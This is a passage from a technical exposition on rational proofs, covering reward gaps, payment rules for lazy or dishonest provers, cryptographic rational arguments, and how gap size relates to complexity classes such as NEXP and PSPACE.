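The importer therefore has to shrink the first payment. If she divides it by 10,000, his gain from misreporting a warehouse is at most 0.0002 dollars, no more than the lie costs him. But a false count of bad warehouses now costs him as little as 0.00000002 dollars, and the budget is about 2 dollars, so the second layer has reduced the normalised gap from 1/10⁴ to about 1/10⁸.

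For a circuit with d layers, Azar repeats this step, scaling each count's payment to the smallest loss that the protocol for the layers below guarantees. Each additional layer therefore divides the gap by about n². The payment for the circuit's final gate is the smallest, because the prover's later answers determine what he earns for the earlier ones. This reverses the order used for a series of counting questions, where the later payments had to be smaller.

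| Layers (100 inputs per gate) | Normalised gap | Budget for a loss of at least 1 dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 dollars |
| 2 | 10⁻⁸ | 100 million dollars |
| 3 | 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion dollars |

Azar's budget of about n²ᵈ is polynomial for any fixed number of layers d, but affordable only for very shallow circuits. If d grows with log n, the gap becomes negligible.

*Rational Proofs against Rational Verifiers* (Inasawa and Yasunaga, 2017) describes a variant by Guo and her co-authors in which the prover sends only each gate's output bit instead of a count. If no gate has more than m inputs, each layer's payment is 1/(1 + 2m²) times that of the layer below, or 1/20,001 when m is 100. This keeps the prover honest. If payments for a particular gate range from 0 to 1, a wrong output bit there costs him at least 1/m², while the payments for all the layers above add up to at most 1/(2m²),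 so he loses at least twice as much as he could gain.

Partial totals help with circuits too. With 128 warehouses of 128 crates each, the importer can repeatedly halve the set of warehouses until one remains, then halve that warehouse's crates until she has two to open. This takes 13 random choices and catches a lie with probability at least 1/8,192. The scheme with two Brier payments needs only two random choices, but its gap is about 1 in 268 million.

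### How small a gap can a fast verifier produce?

Chen and colleagues prove that the gaps in super-efficient proofs cannot be negligible, however badly the payments are designed. Their proof relies on the verifier's short running time. A verifier that runs for at most a constant times log n steps can write payments with at most that many digits, so two different payments differ by at least 1/nᵏ for some constant k. It can also toss at most that many coins, so every possible payment has a probability of at least 1/nʲ for another constant j. If two strategies have different expected payments, the difference is therefore at least 1/nᵏ⁺ʲ.

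Under the importer's original rule, every payment is a multiple of 1/n² of the budget, so averaging over n equally likely entries gives a multiple of 1/n³. At n = 1,000, this guarantees a gap of at least 10⁻⁹, and the true gap is 10⁻⁶.

A proof that honesty pays strictly more in such a protocol is therefore also a proof that the gap is noticeable. The result applies only to provers who don't toss coins, and it may have little practical use when the constants are large. A guarantee of 1/n¹⁰ is noticeable by definition, but at n = 1,000 it is only 10⁻³⁰.

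For a polynomial-time verifier, the same reasoning guarantees only the exponentially small gap mentioned earlier. In the protocol for counting satisfying assignments, the guaranteed gap is 1/8ⁿ of the budget and the true gap is 1/4ⁿ.

### When the verifier wants to pay less

Azar and Micali assume that the verifier follows the rules, but with a small gap and a large budget, it has much more to gain from cheating than the prover does. In the earlier example, 900 of the 1,000 bits are 1 and the budget is 1 million dollars. After an honest report, the verifier should pay 910,000 dollars on average. If it looks through the list until it finds a 0, which takes about ten tries, and pretends to have picked that entry at random, it pays only 190,000 dollars. This saves it 720,000 dollars on average, while the prover's smallest lie changes his expected payment by 1 dollar.

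A prover who expects this has no reason to be honest. If he reports 500 instead of 900, he receives $750,000 whichever entry the verifier reads, which is $560,000 more than he would get for the truth.

Inasawa and Yasunaga show that the same problem arises in threshold circuits, where the verifier chooses which wire to follow at each gate. If some wires lead directly to the input, the verifier can avoid the larger payments for the layers below by choosing one of those. Even when all paths have the same length, it can choose a gate with a lower expected payment. In their example, the final gate has two gates below it, with four inputs each. The first gate needs at least two 1s to output 1, and all its inputs are 0. The second needs at least one 1, and all its inputs are 1. The prover reports both outputs correctly, but his expected payment is 15/8 for the first gate and 7/8 for the second,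 so the verifier can save money by always choosing the second.

They solve this by having the two parties choose the wire jointly. The prover picks a random number and sends a cryptographic hash of it, which commits him to the number without revealing it. The verifier replies with another random number. The prover then reveals his, and the sum of the two determines the wire. Neither party can control the sum, and a prover who reveals a number that doesn't match the hash receives nothing. By hashing repeatedly, the prover can commit to the numbers for all the layers at once, so the protocol needs only three messages however many layers there are. The security proof shows that neither party can gain more than a negligible amount by departing from the protocol, assuming that the hash is an ideal random function and that both parties have limited computing power.

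Joint coin tossing doesn't stop the verifier from leaving without paying, so Campanelli and Datta suggest using smart contracts. A smart contract is a program that many computers run together on a blockchain, and it can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. The importer could put her budget into such a contract before the inspector reports, and neither could then change the payment. The contract would have to hold the largest possible payment, so with a gap of one in a million she would still need to set aside a million dollars for a penalty of 1 dollar.

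*It Takes Two* (2024) discusses the "verifier's dilemma", an incentive problem that arises on blockchains when self-interested participants are supposed to check proofs. If the rules deter all cheating, every proof is valid, and a participant can save effort by approving proofs without looking at them. But if everyone does this, provers can again cheat safely. Of the two ways to pay for a sum, partial totals seem more vulnerable to this problem, since an honest prover passes every check and a lazy participant can approve the payment without checking. The Brier payment usually depends on which entry is drawn, so someone has to read that entry to calculate the payment.

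Smart contracts also work best when the prover only has to send one message, but the known rational proofs for non-trivial computations are interactive. The usual way to remove interaction from a proof is the Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's coins with a hash of the messages so far. Campanelli and Datta prove that this destroys the incentive for honesty in the 2013 protocol, even for a single threshold gate. The prover can compute the hash himself and search for a false claim that pays well. For example, if 500 of 1,000 bits are 1, he can try false counts of 501, 502 and so on until the hash selects an entry that is 1. After about two tries, he finds a false count that earns him more than the $750,000 he would get for an honest report.

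## Provers with limited computing power and real costs

In Azar and Micali's model, the prover has unlimited computing power and pays nothing to use it. Real provers have limited power and pay for every step. The verifier benefits from the limit because it can use encryption that the prover cannot break, but the cost gives the prover a reason to skip work, since doing so saves money.

### Rational arguments

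A *rational argument* is a rational proof that only has to work against provers with limited computing power. The idea comes from Guo, Hubáček and colleagues (2014), in *Rational arguments*, and the same four authors restated the definition in 2016. A security parameter κ sets how hard the encryption is to break, and the definition covers all provers whose programs have a size at most polynomial in 2^κ. It sets three conditions for every input x of length n:

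- If the prover is honest, the verifier ends up with the correct value f(x).
- No prover of this size can expect more than the honest prover's reward plus a negligible amount.
- If such a prover gives a wrong answer with probability at least 1/p(n), for some polynomial p, he expects at least 1/q(n) less than the honest prover, for some polynomial q.

The argument is efficient if the verifier's running time grows more slowly than n.

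The definition therefore doesn't require honesty to be exactly the best strategy. A prover can always try to guess the verifier's encryption key. With a 128-bit key, he succeeds with probability about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and he may then be able to profit from seeing the verifier's questions in advance. No protocol that relies on encryption can rule out such gains.

Without the condition on wrong answers, this allowance would make the definition useless, because a verifier who paid 1 dollar for every answer, right or wrong, would satisfy the other two conditions. The condition on wrong answers also excludes the protocol for counting satisfying assignments, in which a prover who is always wrong may lose only 1/4ⁿ of the budget.

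### Asking all the questions at once

Encryption lets the verifier shorten a long conversation to one message each way. When the importer checks a list of 1,024 numbers by partial totals, she makes nine random choices, one at a time. If she sent all nine at once in plain text, the inspector would know which half she would pick each time and could always put the error in the other half.

Guo and colleagues solved this problem with *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for fetching one entry from someone else's table without revealing which one. The inspector writes tables of his replies to every possible series of choices. Each reply in this example depends on at most eight choices, so each table needs at most 256 entries. The importer fetches one entry from each table, all at once. In 2016 they instead used *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets the prover compute directly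 on encrypted questions. This extended their result from shallow circuits to every computation that takes polynomial time.

Both methods need a noticeable reward gap. In the 2016 version, a prover who is wrong with probability μ loses at least

μD − γ,

where D is the normalised gap of the original protocol and γ is a negligible allowance for imperfections in the encryption. Suppose that γ is 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. For a list of 1,000 bits under the importer's original payment rule, D is 10⁻⁶ and γ makes no practical difference. For counting satisfying assignments, D is 1/4ⁿ, which equals γ when the formula has 40 variables. With more variables the bound is negative, so it no longer guarantees that lying costs the prover anything.

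The security proof fails for the same reason. It has to show that anyone who could profit by lying in the encrypted protocol could also break the encryption. The attacker would give the prover either real encrypted questions or encrypted nonsense, and check whether the prover earns more with the real ones. If the difference is noticeable, the attacker can detect it in polynomially many runs, which contradicts the security of the encryption. A negligible difference is consistent with secure encryption, which still leaves an attacker a negligible advantage. If D is also negligible, that advantage may be enough to make lying profitable.

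To keep γ below 1/4ⁿ with stronger encryption, the verifier would need keys whose length grows at least in proportion to n, and it could then no longer finish in fewer than n steps.

### A rational proof inside an ordinary proof

Guo and her co-authors proved that when the verifier uses a rational proof with reward gap D to answer the final question of an interactive proof with soundness s, the combined protocol has a reward gap of at least D(1 − s).

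The result requires an interactive proof with completeness 1, so that an honest prover always passes. The verifier must choose its question using only the input and its own coins, and must not reveal it too early, or the prover could adapt his earlier messages to the question. Payments must also never be negative.

To prove the result, fix the question and let w be an honest prover's expected payment for answering it. Consider a prover who has made a false claim about the whole computation.

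- If he passes the interactive proof and answers the question truthfully, he expects at most w.
- If he passes and answers the question falsely, he expects at most w − D.
- If he fails, he receives 0. This is also at most w − D, because a prover who lies in the rational proof expects at least 0 and at most w − D.

The prover therefore loses at least D unless he passes with a truthful answer. Let a be the probability that he does so, averaged over the verifier's coins, and let W be the average of w over all questions. His expected payment is then at most

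W − (1 − a)D.

When the prover answers the question truthfully, the verifier has the same information as if it had worked out the answer itself. By the soundness of the interactive proof, the probability a that a false claim passes is then at most s. An honest prover always passes and expects W, so the gap between the honest and dishonest provers' expected rewards is at least D(1 − s).

The proof fixes the question before comparing payments because some questions pay an honest prover more than others, and a dishonest prover might pass more often on those.

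For shallow circuits, Guo and her co-authors use a 2008 interactive proof by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. Its soundness is 1/2, so combining it with a rational proof halves the rational proof's gap. A better interactive proof could at most double the combined gap, while a better rational proof can increase it far more. In this construction, the verifier asks for a weighted sum over the whole input. Suppose the sum has 2²⁰ terms, about a million, from the field of size 2⁶⁴. The summation protocol with Brier payments has a gap of 1/2⁴⁸, and the combined protocol has a gap of 1/2⁴⁹, so the verifier would need a budget of 563 trillion dollars to make every lie cost at least 1 dollar. If the verifier instead buys the sum by partial totals, the gap is 1/2¹⁹ before the halving and 1/2²⁰ after it. A budget of 1.05 million dollars is then enough, but the protocol needs 19 more rounds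 of messages.

### A prover who reads only a sample

With a noticeable gap, a prover who gives a wrong answer loses some reward, but computing the right answer may cost him more than he would lose. None of the papers named so far contains the following calculation, so here are all the steps.

A verifier wants to know how many of n bits are 1, and uses the importer's original payment rule with budget B. If the prover's stated fraction is off by e, he loses Be² on average. The true fraction is q, and the prover pays c for each entry he reads. Instead of reading all n, he reads k entries at random and reports the fraction of 1s among them. The average squared error of such an estimate is its variance, q(1 − q)/k, so he expects to lose

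Bq(1 − q)/k.

For a list of a million bits with q = 0.3, a prover who samples 1,000 bits does a thousandth of the work and loses on average 0.21/1,000 of the budget, or about 0.02%. A prover who reads nothing and reports one half would lose 4%.

The best sample size is the one that minimises the cost of reading plus the expected loss, ck + Bq(1 − q)/k. This happens at

k = √(Bq(1 − q)/c).

Reading the whole list becomes the best choice when this k reaches n, which takes a budget of

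B = cn²/(q(1 − q)).

(The formulas ignore the fact that a prover who never reads the same entry twice has slightly smaller errors. Including it changes the required budget by only about one part in n.)

An honest count costs the prover only cn, so the budget has to be n/(q(1 − q)) times that cost, or 4.76 million times in this example. If reading an entry costs a ten-thousandth of a cent, an honest count costs 1 dollar, and the prover responds to different budgets as follows.

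| Budget | Entries he reads | Typical error in his count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 4,583 | 6,750 |
| 10,000 dollars | 45,826 | 2,090 |
| 1 million dollars | 458,258 | 500 |
| 4.76 million dollars | 1,000,000 | 0 |

With the largest of these budgets, the verifier pays an honest prover an average of 3.76 million dollars for 1 dollar's worth of work. Even if the prover pays a nonrefundable deposit of three quarters of the budget up front, the verifier's average net payment is about 190,000 dollars. A verifier that could read the list at a cost close to the prover's would spend less by counting the bits itself.

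Prior knowledge lets the prover do even less work. Suppose he knows that each bit is 1 with probability 0.3, independently of the others. He can report 300,000 without reading anything, and his error will typically be about 460. With a budget of 1 million dollars, he loses 21 cents on average and saves the whole dollar that reading the bits would cost.

A budget of 4.76 million dollars also fails to deter a prover who is lucky or has inside information. If he can name a count that is off by one without reading anything, he loses only B/n² and saves cn. He then earns more by being honest only if B is more than cn³, which is a trillion dollars in this example.

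### Why partial totals deter laziness better

The sampler does well under the Brier rule because small errors reduce his payment only slightly. Under partial totals, he loses the whole payment if one check fails, even if his answer is nearly right.

The prover can still avoid some of the reading if he is allowed to read during the conversation. For a list of 2²⁰ bits at the same cost per entry, he announces any total he likes. When the verifier asks for the totals of the two halves, he counts one half and chooses the other number so that the two add up to the announced total. If the verifier picks the half he counted, he is safe and can stop reading. Otherwise, he repeats this within the other half. On average he reads two thirds of the list, and the verifier catches him with probability at most 1 in 524,288. He saves about 35 cents, so the verifier needs a budget of about $183,000 to make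 this unprofitable.

Campanelli and Gennaro (2015), in *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs*, describe this strategy for circuits in general, where the prover computes one branch correctly in every round. They suggest that the verifier demand immediate replies and pay nothing for late ones, so the prover has to do his reading before he knows where the verifier will look.

For the list of bits, immediate replies reduce the budget the verifier needs from more than 5 million dollars under the Brier rule to just over 2 dollars. Suppose again that each bit is 1 with probability 0.3. The verifier ends up reading a random pair of neighbouring entries. If the prover has not read that pair, his best guess for its total is 0, which is right 49% of the time. A prover who skips a tenth of the pairs therefore loses at least 5.1% of the budget and saves 10% of the reading cost. The same ratio holds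 for any other share, and skipping only one entry of a pair is less profitable, so honesty pays once the budget exceeds cn/0.51, which is 2.06 dollars for this list.

The reward gap alone does not reflect this difference. Deterring a lazy prover depends on how fast his losses grow with the amount of work he skips, but the gap measures only his loss from the lie that costs him least. With partial totals and immediate replies, that lie saves him almost no work. The gap for this list is only 1/524,288, so deterring a prover who wants to save a dollar seems to require a budget of about half a million dollars, but this overstates the amount needed.

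In *Outsourcing Computation*, Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019) use two provers, each of whom maximises his payment minus his computing costs. For a computation that takes T steps and uses S memory cells, their verifier needs time and memory proportional to log S + log T.

Some provers also have to find data before they can answer. For example, a verifier might want to pay someone for storing part of an archive. In Campanelli and colleagues' account, honesty is then more profitable only if the reward, minus the cost of finding the data and running the protocol, exceeds what a prover without the data could net. People with no hope of finding the data should expect to lose money by taking part. The paper suggests making the protocol artificially expensive to run, in the style of a proof of work, though honest provers would also bear that expense.

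### Many quick answers

A prover with many customers can also profit by guessing, because it can give random answers about n lists in the time an honest prover takes to count one list of n bits. Campanelli and Gennaro calculate that under the importer's original rule, a random count earns 4/3 − 1/(3n) dollars on average, whatever the list contains. An honest count earns at most 2 dollars, so two random answers earn more on average than one honest answer. With lists of a million bits, the dishonest prover could collect about 1.33 million dollars in the time it takes to earn 2 dollars honestly. Larger payments don't help, because they increase both incomes by the same factor.

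Campanelli and Gennaro therefore propose a stronger requirement. A prover who spends no more on a series of tasks than an honest prover spends on one should earn at most a tiny amount more in total than the honest prover earns for that one task. The requirement applies to inputs drawn at random from some distribution, since a prover might happen to know the answer for any particular input. A protocol meets the requirement if honest provers always earn the same payment at the same cost, and a prover who does, say, 10% of the work earns at most slightly more than 10% of that payment on average.

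Their protocol applies the method behind partial totals to a circuit instead of a list and repeats it several times. The prover is paid only if he passes every repetition. If he can compute during the conversation, the protocol needs far too many repetitions. For a circuit with 20 layers and a million gates, their condition requires about 14 million, which is more work than the computation itself.

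With immediate replies, a few repetitions are enough for some circuits, such as the one that computes a single output of a fast Fourier transform. Half the gates in this circuit are in the bottom layer, a quarter in the next, and so on. A prover who computes only the bottom three layers does about 7/8 of the work and passes a single check with probability at most 7/8, so his pay is roughly proportional to his work.

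The result also assumes that a prover can't easily guess correct values. This is false for the list of bits, where a prover who has read nothing passes 49% of the time, so three blind answers together earn more than one honest count. Here too the verifier can repeat the check. With 20 repetitions, a blind prover passes with probability 6 × 10⁻⁷, and a million blind answers together earn less than one honest answer.

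### The gap in practical rational arguments

The 2016 arguments are impractical because fully homomorphic encryption requires too much computation. Campanelli and colleagues avoid it by starting from modern cryptographic proofs, in which the prover encodes his computation as polynomials and the verifier asks for their values at random points. The prover uses cryptography to back up his answers about polynomials that encode his own intermediate results. He gives rational proofs for those that encode public data, such as the program and its input, and the verifier looks up only a few entries. The number of messages grows with the logarithm of the input length, whereas the 2016 arguments need only two.

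The gap follows the same pattern as in the composition result. If the rational proofs have gap D, the whole argument has a gap of at least D(1 − ε₁ − ε₂), where ε₁ is the soundness of the underlying proof and ε₂ is the chance that the cryptographic part fails. Both are tiny in practice, so nearly all of D remains.

But D itself is small. For a computation of size T, a single run has a gap of about 1/T, and r repetitions raise it to at least

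1 − (1 − 1/T)ʳ.

For T = 2²⁰, a prover who lies in a single run loses about a millionth of the honest reward. The paper proposes a target gap of one over the cube root of T, which takes about T^(2/3) repetitions, or about 10,400 here. The cube root of 2²⁰ is about 102, so the resulting gap is about 1%, not roughly 5% as the paper states. A gap of 5% would take about 54,000 repetitions.

The verifier also has to keep the number of repetitions below the length of the input, or it loses the advantage of not reading the whole input. With the cube-root gap, this limits the method to computations of size less than about n^1.5. The method cannot achieve a constant gap under this restriction, because the number of repetitions would have to grow in proportion to T.

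## What a larger gap costs in problems that can be solved

A verifier with time to read its whole input can offer a constant gap, but it may then be able to get fewer problems solved. Chen, McCauley and Singh worked out the difference by comparing complexity classes, which are sets of problems that can be solved with similar amounts of a resource such as time or memory.

### Two protocols for NEXP

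A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class *NP* if every "yes" has a certificate that a verifier can check in polynomial time. For example, if the question is whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, the assignment is the certificate. *NEXP* is defined the same way, except that the certificate can be exponentially long and checking it can take exponential time.

One of the hardest problems in NEXP is to decide whether a large table can be filled with 0s and 1s so that it passes a huge number of tests. Each test depends on three entries, and a short formula describes all the tests. A table with 1,024 entries might have to pass 2⁴⁰ tests, or about 1.1 trillion.

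One prover is probably not enough to solve every problem in NEXP. With a single prover, ordinary interactive proofs and rational proofs both solve exactly PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and complexity theorists believe that NEXP is larger. With two provers who cannot talk to each other, ordinary interactive proofs solve all of NEXP.

Chen and colleagues (2015) give two rational protocols for NEXP. One is the conversion described earlier, which pays 1/2 for "no" and, for "yes", pays 1 if an ordinary two-prover proof succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its gap is at least 1/6, but the ordinary proof is technically complex and adds a lot of computation and communication, though only a polynomial amount.

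The other protocol needs no ordinary proof. It works as follows.

1. The first prover announces "yes" or "no" and states how many tests the best possible table passes. If the two statements contradict each other, the verifier pays −1 and stops.
2. The verifier picks two tests at random and asks the first prover for the six table entries they depend on. It asks the second prover for one of these six, also picked at random.
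3. If the provers disagree about that entry, the verifier pays −1. If they agree but the first test fails, it pays 0. If the first test passes, it pays for the stated count by the Brier rule, using the result of the second test, and divides this payment by 11.

The second prover has to answer a single question without knowing the others, so his possible answers form a fixed table. If the first prover departs from this table in at least one of the six entries, the verifier notices with probability at least 1/6 and pays −1. If it doesn't notice, it pays at most 2/11. The provers can therefore expect at most −1/6 + (5/6)(2/11), or −1/66, while they can always expect at least 0 by agreeing. If the verifier divided by 10 instead of 11, this upper bound would be 0.

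The provers also need a reason to choose the best table. The Brier rule alone doesn't give them one, because it pays an honest forecaster just as much for a table that fails every test as for one that passes every test. In both cases the result is certain. The first test removes this symmetry. If the table passes a fraction q of the tests, provers who report the count honestly expect

q(2 − 2q + 2q²)/11,

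which increases with q. They therefore do best by filling in the table as well as possible and then reporting the true count.

This argument doesn't cover the case where no table passes even one test, because the provers then earn 0 whether they say "yes" or "no". The verifier can fix this by skipping the first test half the time. Honest provers then earn (1 + q³)/11 on average, which is positive even when q is 0.

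Once the verifier in this protocol has translated its problem into a table and tests, its computation and messages grow only in proportion to the length of the formula. But the gap is tiny. Suppose a perfect table exists for N tests, and the provers say "no" and claim that the best table passes N − 1 of them. They lose only 2/(11N²). Payments range from −1 to 2/11, so the normalised gap is about 2/(13N²), or 1.3 × 10⁻²⁵ with 2⁴⁰ tests. On a million-dollar budget, the provers would lose about 10⁻¹⁹ dollars by lying, compared with at least 167,000 dollars under the conversion.

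Chen and colleagues ask whether some protocol for NEXP has both a constant, or at least noticeable, gap and only linear overhead. The later papers discussed below do not answer this question.

### Counting questions to an oracle

Some problems are harder than NEXP because solving them takes the answers to several NEXP questions. Complexity theorists model such problems with a machine that has an *oracle*, a device that answers any question from a given class in one step. The machine's questions are *parallel* if it must submit them all before it receives any answers.

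Chen and colleagues proved that the size of the gap corresponds to the number of questions. For provers who share their payment, they found that

- protocols with a constant gap solve exactly the problems that a polynomial-time machine can solve with a constant number of parallel NEXP questions,
- protocols with a noticeable gap solve exactly those that it can solve with polynomially many,
- protocols with an exponentially small gap solve exactly the problems that an exponential-time machine can solve with parallel NP questions.

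The proof has two directions. For the first, suppose a machine solves a problem by making g parallel NEXP queries. The provers announce the final answer. The verifier then runs the machine until it has produced its queries, uses the conversion protocol to get the answer to each one, and finishes the computation with these answers. If the result matches the announced answer, the verifier pays the provers the average of the g payments from the conversion protocol. Otherwise it pays them −1.

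Honest provers expect a payment of at least 1/2, so a contradiction is never worthwhile. A payment of 0 for a contradiction would be enough to deter them, and it would keep the budget at 1. To mislead the verifier without a contradiction, the provers must answer at least one of the g questions wrongly. They lose at least 1/6 on that question, which lowers the average by at least 1/(6g). With 100 questions, the verifier needs a budget of 600 dollars to make a wrong final answer cost the provers at least 1 dollar.

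In the other direction, suppose a protocol with payments between 0 and 1 has a gap of 1/g. A machine with an NEXP oracle can find the right answer without any provers. It cuts the payment range into 2g intervals of width 1/(2g) and asks two questions about each interval:

- Do the provers have a strategy whose expected payment lies in this interval?
- Do they have such a strategy that also announces "yes"?

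The machine then finds the highest interval for which the answer to the first question is "yes". This interval contains the expected payment of the best strategy, which announces the right answer. Every strategy that announces the wrong answer earns at least 1/g less, so its payment lies in a lower interval. The machine can therefore get the right answer from the second question for the highest "yes" interval.

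These questions are in NEXP because a strategy can serve as the certificate. The strategy is an exponentially long table with a reply to every possible message. An exponential-time check can calculate the expected payment by going through every outcome of the verifier's coin tosses.

For a gap of 1/6, the machine uses 12 intervals and asks 24 questions. The conversion protocol has this gap and answers only one NEXP question, so the two directions match only up to a constant factor. If a protocol could answer every problem that takes g questions with a gap larger than 4/g, then fewer than g questions would always be enough. Complexity theorists doubt this, so the gap probably has to shrink in inverse proportion to the number of questions, whatever payment rule the verifier uses.

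Chen and colleagues point out that even rational proofs with a constant gap can solve every NEXP problem and every problem whose "no" answers have certificates of the NEXP kind, since the verifier can swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". Ordinary proofs with several provers solve only NEXP problems, which probably don't include all these reversed problems.

### Why the questions have to be parallel

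The averaging protocol can fail if the machine chooses its second question after seeing the first answer. Suppose the right answer to the first question is "no". After a "no", the machine asks a second question whose right answer is also "no". After a "yes", it asks one whose right answer is "yes". Honest provers earn 1/2 for each question, or 1 in total. If they falsely answer "yes" to the first question, they may still expect 1/3 for it, and they then earn 1 for an honest "yes" to the second, which raises their total to 4/3.

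The verifier can avoid this by asking, in parallel, every question that might come up. If a machine asks k questions one after another, there is one possible first question, at most two possible second questions, at most four possible third questions, and so on, for a total of at most 2ᵏ − 1. For a constant number of successive questions, the gap stays constant. But for 20 successive questions, the verifier may have to ask about a million, and the gap falls to about 1 in 6.3 million.

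Another solution is to scale down some of the payments, as Azar and Micali did for a series of counting questions. Musatov and Potapov (2023), in *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs*, use this method for a single prover. They prove that one rational proof with k rounds can replace any polynomial-time machine that asks successive questions, each of which a rational proof with k rounds can answer. Their result guarantees no reward gap larger than the exponentially small one that every rational proof has. A verifier who accepts a gap this small can therefore ask many more dependent questions without more rounds.

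### The largest class and its tiny gap

With an exponentially small gap, the problem can involve exponentially many NEXP questions. The verifier can't list them all, so it spot-checks the computation. Chen and colleagues describe the computation as a circuit with three parts, which work out the questions, answer them, and combine the answers. The verifier picks one gate at random, asks the first prover for its inputs and output, and compares one of these values with the second prover's. If the gate stands for an NEXP question, the verifier also gets the answer from two more provers using the conversion protocol.

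A "yes" earns the provers twice as much as a "no", so the payments have to stop them from tampering with the questions. The provers receive u for a correct ordinary gate and −u for an incorrect one, so each incorrect gate loses them 2u. The circuit computes each question separately, so one incorrect gate can turn at most one "no" question, worth u, into a "yes" question, worth 2u. The provers therefore lose at least u on balance, but only if the verifier picks the gates concerned. In a circuit with 2¹⁰⁰ gates, their expected loss may be less than 10⁻³⁰ of the budget.

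This class is also the set of problems that an exponential-time machine can solve with parallel NP questions. The machine has time to write exponentially long questions, so it can pad an NEXP question with exponentially many 1s. The certificate's length is then at most polynomial in the length of the padded question, so the padded question belongs to NP.

No rational proof with cooperating provers can solve a problem outside this class. The verifier has limited coins and digits, so the reward gap can't be smaller than exponentially small, and exponentially many intervals are therefore enough for the interval argument to work for every protocol.

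Chen and colleagues also show that two provers and three rounds are enough for all three classes. The provers announce the answer, the verifier sends its questions, and the provers reply. Constant and noticeable gaps stay in the same category after this simplification, but for the largest class, a small gap becomes far smaller. The verifier asks one prover for a whole conversation and asks the other how he would continue a random string of messages. It pays 0 unless the random string matches the conversation. A 1,000-bit string matches about once in 10³⁰¹ runs.

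The provers in the model still behave honestly for the sake of that one run, which no real prover would do. A full version of *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017), a later paper by the same authors, uses the same trick and says that exponential gap guarantees "do not lead to meaningful protocols". The class therefore shows what the definition of a rational proof allows, but it is a poor guide to what a verifier could achieve in practice.

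### When a larger gap costs only rounds

With one prover and enough rounds, a verifier can have a constant reward gap and still solve every problem that rational proofs with one prover can solve. Those problems are exactly PSPACE, the same class that ordinary interactive proofs solve. Both "yes" and "no" answers to a PSPACE problem have interactive proofs, so the verifier can ask for a proof of whichever answer the prover announces, and pay 1 if it accepts the proof and 0 if it rejects. An honest prover's expected payment is then the proof's completeness probability, and a dishonest prover's is at most its soundness error. If these are 1 and 1/3, the gap is 2/3.

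The conversion for NEXP guarantees at most half as much, because the verifier can't ask for proof of a "no" answer and so has to pay a flat fee for that answer.

The single prover's verifier gives up speed, because the ordinary proofs for PSPACE take polynomially many rounds. Musatov and Potapov recount that ordinary proofs with a constant number of rounds solve only problems in the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of classes that starts with NP. Rational proofs with a constant number of rounds solve every problem in the *counting hierarchy*, which starts with majority questions and continues with majority questions about the answers to other majority questions. The second level of the counting hierarchy already contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. Azar and Micali's protocol for counting satisfying assignments takes a single message, but its gap is 1/4ⁿ.

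A similar choice arises when an ordinary computer pays quantum computers for answers. Morimae and Nishimura designed single-server protocols with exponentially small gaps, and in 2018 they left open whether a constant or even noticeable gap was possible. *Sumcheck-based delegation of quantum computing to rational server* (2019) achieves a constant gap in a constant number of rounds, with as few as two servers that cannot communicate with each other. The gap is 1/3, which equals the difference between the completeness and soundness of the underlying proof.

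### A verifier with very little memory

The correspondence between gaps and questions also holds for a much weaker verifier and a single prover. Chen and colleagues (2018) consider a verifier that runs in polynomial time but has only logarithmic memory and tosses only logarithmically many coins. It can keep a few counters, for example, but can't store its input. The prover sends one message of polynomial length, and the verifier then computes the payment. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a gap of 1/g, such protocols solve exactly the problems that a polynomial-time machine can solve with g parallel NP questions, up to a constant factor in the number of questions.

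The proof is nearly the same as for NEXP. By an earlier result, every NP problem has an ordinary proof that a verifier with this little memory can check. The verifier converts this proof in the same way, paying 1/2 for "no", and then averages the payments for g questions. In the other direction, a machine divides the range of payments into 2g intervals and asks an NP oracle about each one. These questions are in NP instead of NEXP because the prover sends only one message, which is short enough to serve as a certificate. The verifier tosses few enough coins that there are only polynomially many outcomes, so a polynomial-time check can go through all of them.

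For example, suppose the verifier has a list of the friendships among 1,000 people and wants to know about the largest group who are all friends with each other.

| What the verifier wants to know | Parallel NP questions | Guaranteed gap | Budget for a loss of at least 1 dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there such a group of 50? | 1 | 1/6 | 6 dollars |
| Does the largest group have exactly 50 people? | 2 | 1/12 | 12 dollars |
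| Does the largest group have an odd number of people? | 1,000 | 1/6,000 | 6,000 dollars |

We can find out whether the largest group has exactly 50 people by asking only whether there is a group of 50 and whether there is one of 51. The simplest way to find out whether its size is odd is to ask about every size from 1 to 1,000.

Many problems have the same form as the last example. In *Hausdorff Reductions and the Exponential Hierarchies*, Malizia (2024) studies problems built from an ordered list of questions in which a "no" is never followed by a "yes". The answer to the whole problem is "yes" if the last "yes" has an odd position in the list. When the questions are in NP and the list has polynomial length, this form covers every problem that can be solved with polynomially many parallel NP questions.

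A verifier that runs for only logarithmic time can solve many of the same problems, but no known protocol gives it a constant gap. Chen and colleagues show that with two provers and logarithmic communication, it can solve every problem that can be solved with polynomially many parallel NP queries. With only a constant number of bits of communication, a second prover doesn't help, and the verifier can solve only the problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can.

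As with sums, the gaps in these protocols are only polynomially small, because a verifier that looks up a few friendships will probably miss the one that decides the answer. Ordinary proofs with such fast verifiers have the same difficulty. Researchers usually relax soundness in response, so that the verifier only has to reject inputs that differ in many places from every input that makes the claim true. A verifier with logarithmic memory has time to read the whole list, so its gap doesn't have to shrink as the list grows.

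### Provers who do not share their pay

All the protocols in which several provers share a payment treat the provers as a team. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2019) instead assumes that each prover maximises his own payment. In the paper's example, Arthur hires Merlin to solve a problem and Megan to check Merlin's answer. Arthur wants to pay them so that Megan agrees with Merlin when he is right and contradicts him when he is wrong.

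When provers are paid separately, it is less clear what they will do. Chen and colleagues require each prover to choose his best reply at every point in the conversation. At points that the provers' plans would never reach, his choice must be best whatever he believes about how the conversation got there. Two provers could still get stuck in a bad arrangement that neither can improve alone. Chen and colleagues therefore also assume that, in each self-contained part of the conversation, the provers settle on an arrangement that pays each of them at least as much as any other would.

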